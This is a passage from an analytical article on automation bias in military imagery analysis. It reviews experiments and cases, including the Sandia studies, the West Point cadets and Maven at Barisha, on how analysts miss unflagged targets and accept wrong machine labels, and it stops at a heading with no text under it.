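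An analyst may also not know that she has searched badly. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (2017) describes an experiment where people looked at a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. They did no better than guessing. An analyst who has checked only the six boxes marked in a picture could easily believe that she has searched the whole picture.

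### The search for missile sites in China

The best public evidence that flags help comes from a search for surface-to-air missile sites on China's south-east coast. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) compared people searching by eye with people checking a detector's suggestions.

Three University of Missouri students searched by eye. They averaged about 700 hours' experience with satellite imagery but had none with missile sites. Six other people searched with the detector's help. Four of them had never analysed satellite imagery, and the other two had at least 1,000 hours' experience.

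The detector was trained on 94 Chinese sites outside the search area. It scanned 88,640 square kilometres and produced about 2,100 candidates, which covered 0.15% of that area. A web page showed the candidates one at a time, in ranked order within each block of the map, and the searcher pressed a key to accept or reject each one.

| | By eye (3 people) | Aided novices (4) | Aided, experienced (2) |
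|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 57 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sites found, out of 16 | 12 to 15 | 11 to 15 | 15 each |
| Average recall | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| Average precision | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| F1 | 90% | 90% | 97% |

The novices matched more experienced people while working 81 times faster, counting only human time. The computers needed about 13 hours to scan the area, after roughly a day spent preparing and training the detector. An agency would readily accept the extra time, since computers can run all night and a trained detector can search the next province too.

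The novices reviewed 2,100 candidates in 42 minutes, spending about 1.2 seconds on each. Fewer than 1% of the candidates were missile sites, and one novice rejected four real sites shown on the page.

All six aided searchers missed a site near the coast that all three unaided students found. The detector had recognised it with 99.999% confidence, but a later step in the software deleted any detection with no others next to it, on the assumption that a lone detection was probably an error. The web page showed only candidates, so the six could not have found the site however carefully they looked.

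The samples were very small, and none of the people who searched by eye had experience with missile sites. Two of the people who searched with the system's help did, but one of them was a co-author who had prepared the training materials. These weaknesses cast little doubt on the speed advantage because it is so large. The claim of equal accuracy is less certain because it rests on 16 sites and seven people.

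Missile sites also suit this method because they are often more than 200 metres across and have a recognisable ring of launch pads. The candidate list contained about one false alarm per 43 square kilometres, compared with the ten per square kilometre that The Economist's review reported for Maven in Ukraine. At ten per square kilometre, checking the false alarms would take 12 seconds per square kilometre, even at 1.2 seconds each, while the students searching by eye needed only 2.3 seconds. Tanks take much longer to find by eye than missile sites, so flags might still speed up a search for tanks, but by far less than 81 times.

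A follow-up, *Broad area search and detection of surface to air missile sites* (2020), greatly reduced the detection errors over almost the same area by combining detections of a site's component parts.

### What people overlook outside the boxes

In Missouri, the software hid everything it hadn't selected. Most military displays show the whole image with boxes around what the software flagged, so the analyst can still search the rest, but she may not.

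Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested target cues for soldiers' helmet displays in 1999. People looked for military targets hidden in a simulated landscape, sometimes with a cue pointing to the target, while also monitoring information on the display. The cues helped them detect the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected targets that had no cue, some of which were more important than the cued ones.

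Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) returned to the problem with newer headsets in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*. They had 56 people look for a particular object among 48 in a room, either unaided or with imperfect cues. The cues made people faster and more accurate, but people sometimes relied on them too much.

Eye-tracking helps explain why people miss targets that software doesn't flag. In 2012 Drew and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 47 untrained people looking for a target in a noisy image. For some of them, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people detected targets better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people who had no marks, and they looked at less of the image. In another experiment the marks gave information about what an object was. Those marks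 produced no measurable benefit and no significant increase in misses, but people still searched less of the image.

Boxes seem to work largely by getting people to look. In *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, researchers drew a yellow box around every one of 24 items, so the boxes gave no hint about which was the target. People still missed fewer of the faintest targets than they did without boxes. In a picture full of boxes, a faint object without one gets none of this help and has to compete with the boxed objects for attention.

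In the experiment closest to an intelligence analyst's work, people looked for a mobile missile launcher in 180 radar images. They saw each image once without help and once with four boxes drawn by software. The boxes made people more confident, but not more accurate or faster overall. When all four boxes were false alarms, people did worse than with no boxes. This American military experiment is rather old, so its software would be poor by today's standards, but its findings about how people respond to the boxes may still apply.

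### The Sandia experiments

The most thorough recent measurements come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments in which people looked at pictures of ten shapes on a cloudy background and decided whether one was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other shapes looked like Ts but had the bar off to one side. Blue boxes marked what a simulated detector had found. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so they could control exactly how often the detector was wrong and make sure that the targets it missed were no harder to see than those it found.

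In one experiment, 37 people working without a detector's boxes gave the right answer 80% of the time and found about 74% of the targets. In another, 208 people who were shown boxes were right 87% of the time when the detector was 50% accurate, and 97% of the time when it was 95% accurate. So the boxes helped overall, even when they were wrong or missing half the time.

Flags helped much less with targets that the detector missed. People found about two-thirds of those targets when the detector was 70% or 80% accurate, but 52% when it was 90% accurate. The 52% figure is rough because it rests on only four pictures per person, but it suggests that people search less carefully when the detector is usually right.

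These numbers probably understate the harm, because the people who had boxes were chosen from workers with a record of careful answers and the people without boxes weren't. A third experiment, with 587 people, dropped that requirement. Where the detector's only errors were misses, people found 48% of the targets it missed when it was 70% accurate, 43% when it was 80% accurate and 37% when it was 90% accurate. Compared with the 74% that people found unaided, the boxes cut success on these targets by a third to a half.

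Most of these people kept searching, but not thoroughly enough. They spent about as long on the pictures where they overlooked the target as on those where they found it.

Errors of omission like these also occur outside visual search. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka asked whether people are less vigilant when a machine is also monitoring. In an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without an automated aid responded to 97% of certain events. Those whose aid did not alert them to the same events responded to 59%, although their instruments were working perfectly.

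### Evidence from hospitals

Radiologists have used detection software for more than two decades, so medicine offers evidence from professionals doing their real jobs. Some early studies of mammogram software found that radiologists caught more cancers with it, others found almost no effect, and several found that they became worse at spotting cancers the software hadn't marked. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) saw the same problem in their experiments, where people more often misjudged a mass that lay outside the software's prompt. But when people were looking for a range of targets, the prompts removed the usual tendency to miss rare ones more often.

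Newer software has done better. Al-Refai and colleagues' survey reports a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which radiologists with an AI system found 13.8% more breast cancers than those without, or about 114 for every 100. A net gain like this can still include some extra misses. For example, if the software leads radiologists to 20 more cancers but makes them overlook six others, the total rises by 14.

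When flags appear may also matter. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) points out that a radiologist who sees CAD marks only after her own reading can search as usual, whereas marks shown from the start may change how she searches. With live drone video, flags are always present from the start because analysts have no time for an unaided look.

Finding one target can end a search before the others are found. Biggs explains in *Getting satisfied with "satisfaction of search"* (2017) that when a picture contains several targets, the one a person has found can interfere with the search for others. Radiologists have known about this effect for decades. It happens without software, but flags make it an easy mistake. An analyst who has confirmed a flagged launcher has a result to report, and may never look at the unflagged command vehicle parked behind it.

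The hospital evidence applies only partly to intelligence work. Radiologists work with more uniform images and look for a short list of diseases, while an analyst may need to notice something that nobody thought to train a detector to find.

### False alarms and misses do different damage

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when the machine raises a flag, and reliance, which means assuming nothing is there when it doesn't. False alarms mostly reduce compliance. Misses should reduce reliance, but only if people notice them.

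A false alarm is easy to notice because the box shows where to check. In the Sandia experiment with the more careful workers, people correctly rejected 94% of the false alarms from a 70% accurate detector and 89% from a 90% accurate one. They did much worse with targets the detectors missed, since no box marked where to look. Even people specifically warned about missed targets found only 30% to 32% of those targets.

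False alarms take up people's time and eventually make them trust the alarms less. Matzen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people did a tracking task while an aid monitored a system for them. People performed worse when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. Checking each alarm slowed them down, and they also made more mistakes when the alarms were real. With the miss-prone aid, they watched the raw data themselves.

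In four experiments published in 2014, Manzey and colleagues had people run a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time. When people couldn't check an alarm, and half or fewer of the alarms were correct, some ignored almost all of them. This behavior nearly disappeared when they could check, but it returned when their workload increased.

An analyst can usually check a flag by looking at the image, so a low threshold needn't make her distrust the system on a quiet day, though it might on a busy one. In the earlier example of 10,000 square kilometres, only one flag in 626 was correct at the low threshold. An analyst with a raid to watch would soon learn to ignore those flags, including the correct one around a real launcher.

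False alarms may also make people better at catching a detector's errors. Matzen and colleagues varied the mix of false alarms and missed targets from a detector that was 90% accurate. When two-thirds of the errors were false alarms, people rejected 89% of the false alarms and found 44% of the missed targets. When only a third were false alarms, people rejected 50% and found 26%. The difference for missed targets could be chance, but it makes sense that an occasional obvious mistake reminds people to check.

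People sometimes ignore good advice as well. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no decisions with an aid whose d′ was 3, which is high. If a person's judgement and the aid's are independent, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

For the analyst with a d′ of 1.68, an ideal team would have a d′ of 3.44. If trucks and lookalikes are equally common, she is right 80% of the time alone, the aid is right 93% of the time, and the ideal team would be right 96% of the time. The real teams did far worse than the ideal, almost as badly as the least efficient ways of combining two opinions that the researchers modelled. They also used the aid's advice less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's.

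So the same people can trust a machine too little when it gives an answer and too much when it gives none. They have to think about an answer to judge it, but nothing prompts them to check a part of the screen without flags.

### When a team finds less than a person alone

A simple formula brings these effects together. Let R be the detector's recall, a the share of correct flags that people accept, and u the share of unflagged objects that they find for themselves. Then

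team recall = R × a + (1 − R) × u

Suppose people searching alone find 70% of the trucks. With flags, they accept 95% of the correct flags but find only 10% of the unflagged trucks, because they have mostly stopped looking elsewhere. If the detector's recall is 0.8, the team finds 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, or 78% of the trucks. If its recall is 0.6, the team finds 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61, or 61%, which is less than the 70% people find without a detector.

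If h is the share that people find alone, the flags increase the number found only when

R > (h − u) ÷ (a − u)

| Share of unflagged trucks that people still find (u) | Recall the detector needs to beat 70% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | any recall above zero |

In the bottom row, flags don't affect the analyst's search elsewhere, so even a poor detector is worth having. In the top row, a detector that finds seven trucks in ten does slight harm. The analyst's habits therefore matter about as much as the quality of the software.

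The example assumes that the trucks the detector misses are no harder for people to see than the others. In practice, a truck under a net is hard for both people and the detector to spot, so u would be low even if people searched as carefully as ever. The example also holds a and u fixed, although the Sandia results suggest that u falls as the detector improves, and Manzey's suggest that a falls as false alarms accumulate. It also gives people the same amount of time with and without flags, and ignores any harm from false alarms.

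The formula fits real numbers reasonably well. In the Missouri search, the web page showed 15 of the 16 sites, so R was 94%. The novices accepted 92% of the real sites they saw, and u was zero. The formula gives 86%, which matches the share the novices found. People searching by eye found 85%. If the software had dropped one more site, the novices would have found about 80%, fewer than the people searching by eye.

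The break-even recall is lower with the Sandia figures. Without a detector, people found 74% of the targets. With one, they accepted about 99% of its correct boxes and found 37% to 48% of the targets it missed. At those rates, a detector needs a recall of about 51% to 60% to break even.

The formula also applies to the Bloomberg comparison, in which soldiers identified 84% of tanks and Maven about 60%. If soldiers accepted 95% of Maven's correct flags, they would also have to find 68% of the tanks it missed to match what they could do alone. In snow, where Maven identified 30%, they would need to find 79% of those it missed. They might manage that. The Sandia volunteers found a much smaller share in an easier task, but they were paid two dollars and were not in danger.

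All of this compares flags with a full search by eye, which is often impossible. If analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the imagery and find 70% of the trucks in it, they will find 7% of the trucks in the whole area. A detector with a recall of 0.6, scanning everything, raises that to 57% even if analysts look only at the flags, provided they have time to check them all. For a doorway that an analyst is already watching closely, the same detector could easily make things worse.

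### Is there a 70% rule?

The top row of the table happens to resemble a well-known rule of thumb that an aid below about 70% reliability is worse than none. Wickens and Dixon reached that conclusion in 2007 after pooling experiments on people working with imperfect diagnostic aids. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at around 75% and suggested as an explanation that people may keep relying on an aid below that level even though they would do better to ignore it.

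The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether it could use the rule to judge if software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was good enough to show to more controllers. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, called the 2007 analysis "informal" and repeated it more rigorously with 12 studies. Their best estimate of the accuracy above which an aid helps was 65%, close to the original. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right half the time might help or hurt.

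The Sandia results are also evidence against a fixed cutoff, since people did better with a detector that was only 50% accurate. That comparison slightly overstates the detector's benefit because of the more careful workers. In the later experiments, which used less strictly selected workers, people were between 80% and 91% accurate with a 70% accurate detector, so in the worst case it made no difference. None of the conditions showed a clear overall loss. But the people in these experiments had no other tasks, and an analyst who is also typing reports and answering a radio has less attention for checking.

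The larger difficulty is that "reliability" in this research means the share of all the aid's decisions that are correct, including decisions not to flag an empty image. Empty images therefore inflate it, as they inflate accuracy. A detector that examines 1,000 images, flags four of the ten that contain a launcher and raises 20 false alarms has a reliability of 97%, well above any proposed cutoff. Without the 970 empty images it correctly left unflagged, the figure is 13%.

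Rein and colleagues ran into this problem. The air traffic software passed the test when they counted many cases where it was right to stay silent, and failed when they counted none. They looked instead for a cutoff in hit rate, false alarm rate or precision, but found no statistically reliable relationship between any of these and how much an aid helped people.

So a claim that a detector is "above 70%" is very weak evidence that it will help an analyst. A commander would learn more from the trial with hidden vehicles suggested earlier, if one group searched by eye, another used the flags, and the testers kept a separate count of the unflagged vehicles each group found.

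## How often do people accept a wrong identification from a machine?

When the system flags a truck, the analyst has to decide whether the label is right. If it labels a water tanker a "launcher" and she accepts that, she makes an error of commission. Published rates for this error run from about 4% to 50%, partly because researchers count it in different ways.

Accepting a wrong label can also be a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Suppose an aircraft must be either friendly or an enemy. A person is right with probability p, the software is right with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the software is right is

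r(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

which is more than one half whenever r is greater than p. If the person is right 77% of the time and the software 90%, the person should give way when they disagree, and will be wrong to do so about 27% of the time. It is automation bias only if people give way more often than the software's reliability justifies.

### Why a wrong label can be convincing

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe the idea that people are "cognitive misers" who simplify decisions whenever they can. When a system labels a vehicle as a launcher, an analyst may only ask whether it could be one, instead of working out what it is. A long cylinder on a truck chassis could be a launcher, so she may accept the label even when it is wrong.

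A label can also act as an anchor, a piece of information that pulls later judgements towards it. Psychologists measure the pull with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If an analyst counts 20 vehicles in a depot, the software counts 60 and she reports 40, she has given the software's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate, so some anchoring is harmless. Anchoring does damage when the software is much worse than the analyst believes.

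The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept a machine's label without checking it. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study where people relied more on automation when they were hurried and another where they relied on it less. Hurried people may accept a label because checking it takes time, or they may ignore it and rely on what they see because reading it also takes time.

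Sharing responsibility with a machine may make a doubtful decision easier to live with. Dobos and colleagues call this "moral buffering". If the outcome is terrible, the operator can put some of the blame on the software or on the commanders who approved it. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns of "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders take a quick answer and move on because they assume the machine has already checked it. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source measures how often either effect occurs.

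There is better evidence that people check less when a machine has usually been right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Similarly, the Sandia volunteers described earlier accepted 6% of the false alarms from a 70% accurate detector and 11% of those from a 90% accurate one.

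People can check a more accurate detector less and still accept fewer errors overall. If every mistake were a false alarm, the less accurate detector would make 30 mistakes in 100 decisions, and people would accept about 1.8 of them. The better detector would make ten, and people would accept 1.1. The danger is greatest when a detector people have come to trust is used somewhere new and starts making 30 mistakes, while people keep checking as if it made ten.

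### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, each lasting 10 or 7 seconds, with some features partly or completely hidden.

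In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, gave an opinion after the participant had answered, and the participant could then change the answer. The instructions described the teammate either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Under both descriptions, the researchers decided at random whether the teammate's advice was right or wrong.

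People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn used a model to estimate the rate at 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

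This curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer equally, whether someone dropped a right answer for a wrong one or corrected a mistake. Few participants also scored near the top of the scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the AI's corrections, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

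People also responded to how good they thought they were at the task and how good the software sounded. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is sensible, since people who can't do the task have more to gain from help. People who trusted AI more than average were more likely to follow a well-tested algorithm than one still in training, but people who trusted it less took little notice of the difference. A long record of testing might therefore do little to persuade a sceptical analyst.

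### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets changed to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI raised the estimated rates to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

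It is odd that both rates double after an adjustment, but the number of trials explains it. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice. That should give about 524 trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, very close to the 516 and 1,592 in the paper. These totals match all trials with AI advice, although the text describes a filter for advice that contradicted the person's first answer.

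About half of the trials behind the 3.9% and 9.0% rates probably had correct advice, which nobody could wrongly accept. Excluding those trials roughly doubles the rates. The adjusted figures are higher because that analysis used only trials with wrong advice.

Even these rates include trials where the person was already wrong before seeing the AI's advice. If a cadet had already called a friendly aircraft an enemy and the AI agreed, the advice didn't cause her error. Practice accuracy, which was 77% for cadets and 52% for civilians, allows a rough correction.

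| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times people changed to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Share of trials where wrong advice contradicted a right answer | about 10% | about 28% to 35% |

The last row is the closest to what a commander would want to know, which is how often people abandon a correct identification after seeing a machine's wrong one. Its figures are also the least certain. The range for civilians allows for their first answers being somewhat more accurate in the real rounds than in practice.

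By any count, the civilians made this error at least twice as often as the cadets. But the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for their adjusted rate is 4.4% to 12.1%.

Even a rate of 8% could lead to many false reports in a search for rare objects. In the earlier example of 10,000 square kilometres, the high threshold produced 100 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. If analysts accepted 95% of the correct flags and 8% of the false ones, they would report 95 real vehicles and 80 that weren't there. At the civilians' rate of 18%, most of the vehicles they reported wouldn't exist.

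### Is aversion really more common?

Algorithm aversion, or trusting software too little, can be as serious as automation bias. In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's computer.

In their own experiment, they found aversion in 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians, far above the rates for automation bias. They conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

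The comparison is misleading because the trials counted as aversion must include many in which people already agreed with the AI. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept hers had nothing to change. If half of the trials had correct advice, people kept their first answer in about 90% of those trials, which is too many for most of them to be rejections of the advice.

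The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer. The cadets had about 258 trials with correct advice. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, the advice agreed with them in about 199 trials and contradicted them in about 59. They accepted the correction in 29 of those 59 trials and rejected it in about 30, far fewer than the 229 rejections in the paper. They accepted wrong advice 20 times. For the civilians, the estimate is 200 to 300 rejections of correct advice, compared with 143 acceptances of wrong advice.

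The cadets probably rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, but by much less than the published figures suggest. They accepted an estimated half of the corrections they needed and only about a tenth of those that would have misled them, so they were evidently checking the aircraft.

It is doubtful that any of this was aversion to algorithms. The cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%). They responded more to testing, changing their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested teammate and 4.6% for one still in training. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, but with a similar gap between cadets and civilians.) Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer. Someone who never changes her answer would score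 as highly averse to both algorithms and human analysts.

### What the cadets can't tell us about analysts

AI is part of the curriculum at West Point, and the cadets scored much higher than the civilians on knowledge of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree. These differences do not by themselves show that education protected the cadets from accepting wrong identifications.

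The adjusted analysis doesn't support that conclusion very well. If background in AI explained the difference, adjusting for it should have narrowed the gap. But the adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% are almost the same as the 8% and 18% from just leaving out the trials with correct advice. Neither attitudes to AI nor background in it had a significant effect of its own. Some other part of West Point training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suspect but say they can't prove.

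The two groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, and the analysis didn't adjust for that. They also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. People's willingness to believe an AI could easily have changed in those years. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, which is true but doesn't rule out such a change.

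The civilians' practice score of 52% is also barely better than chance. By the rule at the start of this section, someone who is guessing should follow any adviser who does better than chance, and half the descriptions mentioned extensive testing. The descriptions didn't include the fact that the advice was right only about half the time. Some of what the paper calls automation bias may have been people sensibly asking for help and getting bad advice.

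Cadets aren't analysts either. They had at most ten seconds per picture and couldn't zoom in, replay a video or ask for another sensor. A working analyst has more ways to catch a mistake, but she may also be listening to a radio, have a report to finish and have already reviewed hundreds of flags. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

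The order of events may matter even more, because everyone in this experiment gave an answer before receiving advice. On most analysts' screens, the label appears with the box, so analysts have no first answer to stick to, which could make them more likely than the cadets to accept a wrong label. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

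### Experts doing their own work

Professionals working on familiar material should be harder to mislead, and some evidence suggests they are. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. They did half the images under time pressure.

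The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had answered correctly without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so part of the 7% may be because people's answers vary when they make a difficult estimate twice.

Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and more when they had to hurry. This suggests that an analyst's rushed count of vehicles in a depot might be wrong by a wider margin than a careful one, but no more often. A yes-or-no test like the one at West Point can't measure the size of an error, because an aircraft is either friendly or not.

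More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with them. Experts have seen more examples to compare a label with. A newcomer sees only a long cylinder on a vehicle labeled as a launcher, but an analyst who has seen many launchers may notice that the launch rail is missing.

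Experience doesn't remove the problem. The 7% is within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in a 2012 review of medical studies. Rosbach and colleagues also cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which reported that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors working alone got 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise the share to about 25%.

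Studies also disagree on whether experts show the bias at all. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. Some found that people accepted wrong recommendations over their own judgement, and others found little or no sign of it. Findings for specialists conflicted even when the systems worked in the same way, by making one recommendation for the user to accept or reject.

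Ziadeh and Knoche blame vague task descriptions, artificial settings and too few tests with the systems' intended users. Most of the studies involved tables, text or medical data, and none of the evidence on experts comes from intelligence analysts checking a detector's flags. An experienced analyst would probably accept fewer wrong labels than a student, but nobody has published the rate for analysts.

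### Soldiers who distrusted the software

Two experiments with military personnel found no automation bias. The larger, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

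*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming accepted without evidence.

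This is important evidence because the participants were military and the decisions resembled real ones. But a comparison between two sources doesn't show how often people accept a wrong identification. The participants could trust software less than they trust officers and still trust it too much. It is also unclear whether their caution was a mistake. Wanting more than a machine's output seems reasonable if a strike might kill many civilians. Shereshevsky himself warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

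A smaller experiment by Dobos and colleagues used displays much closer to an analyst's. In 2024 they showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short videos of an unknown person approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had detector-style boxes and labels, which could be right or wrong, and others had none.

The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. The participants seemed to rely on what they could see themselves. Before the test, the researchers had told participants that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With 81 people making 12 decisions each, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

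In one set of videos, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates for the clearer version imply that participants made the right decision roughly nine times in ten when it was a rifle, but only about three times in ten when it was a camera. They often fired at someone who posed no threat, and correct labels didn't measurably reduce this mistake. A safety report that gave only the automation bias rate of zero would leave out that people had ignored information that could have stopped them from shooting.

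### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The officer who told Manson how he agreed with Maven's conclusions seems to contradict these soldiers. Kraus presents the officer's rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." as a sign of how small the human role in targeting can become.

The anecdote shows that the work allowed at least one officer to approve conclusions very quickly, and that he thought of it as a rhythm. It doesn't show how often he was wrong, because someone listening would have trouble telling careful checking from automatic acceptance. Suppose he saw 100 flags, of which 95 were correct. He would say "accept" 100 times if he accepted them all without looking, and 95 times if he checked each one carefully and caught every mistake.

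Separating the two would take a record of the wrong flags and what he did with them. One officer's account also can't show how common the habit is, and people tend to remember and repeat a striking phrase. Still, his account is a useful warning about the experiments. Their participants made ten or twelve decisions in an unfamiliar task and knew that nobody would die. The officer was describing a routine, and none of these experiments lasted long enough for accepting the machine's identifications to become routine.

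### Bias or orders?

His speed may also have come from his instructions. Suppose a commander orders analysts to forward every flag with a confidence score above 0.9 unless they see an obvious mistake. An analyst who forwards a flag on a water tanker has followed that procedure, which didn't require her to use her own judgement, however good it might be.

At the end of their paper, Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias in individuals from faults in standard procedures. If senior officers instruct staff, through those procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the officers, and testing individuals won't reveal it. Horowitz and Kahn describe a case from 2003, when two accidents involving Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. An automated aid had made an error, and established practice was to default to the automated settings.

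A speed target can make analysts rely on the machine even if nobody orders them to trust it. Under the Army's goal of a thousand decisions an hour, each member of a targeting cell would have about 72 seconds per decision. If checking a flag properly takes three minutes, most flags would not get a proper check. Training analysts to be more sceptical would do little about that unless they were also allowed to work more slowly.

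The two causes are hard to separate because people who follow such a procedure for months may come to believe in it. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams. Researchers could give similar teams the same flags under different orders and compare how many wrong ones each team accepted. If teams accepted far fewer when the orders allowed more time, the commander would have to change the orders before blaming the analysts.

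## What happened when flagged items led to strikes?

Outsiders can trace very few strikes to a particular flagged item, because militaries seldom disclose which software they used to help choose a target. Most public detail comes from journalists, monitoring groups and unnamed officials. In each case, it helps to separate what the machine flagged, what people checked, what went wrong and what remains secret.

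### Barisha: a vehicle that people had missed

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound.

Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept published with a monitoring group. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

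If this account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle in an area nobody was watching, which is the kind of alert special operations troops had asked Maven for. The mistake came afterward, when people decided that a vehicle near a raid was a threat. When a detector marks every vehicle, a detection is not evidence that the vehicle is a threat, although a box that suddenly appears during a raid may feel like a warning.

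The public doesn't know what anyone checked before the attack. The commander may have seen a minute of clear video or a few seconds of a moving dot, and may not have known that software had found the vehicle.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public broadcaster, but never released the results, so nobody outside the military can tell whether the men did anything that looked hostile from the air. Maven's part in the attack became public only about seven years later.

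### Iraq, 2024: "no way of knowing"

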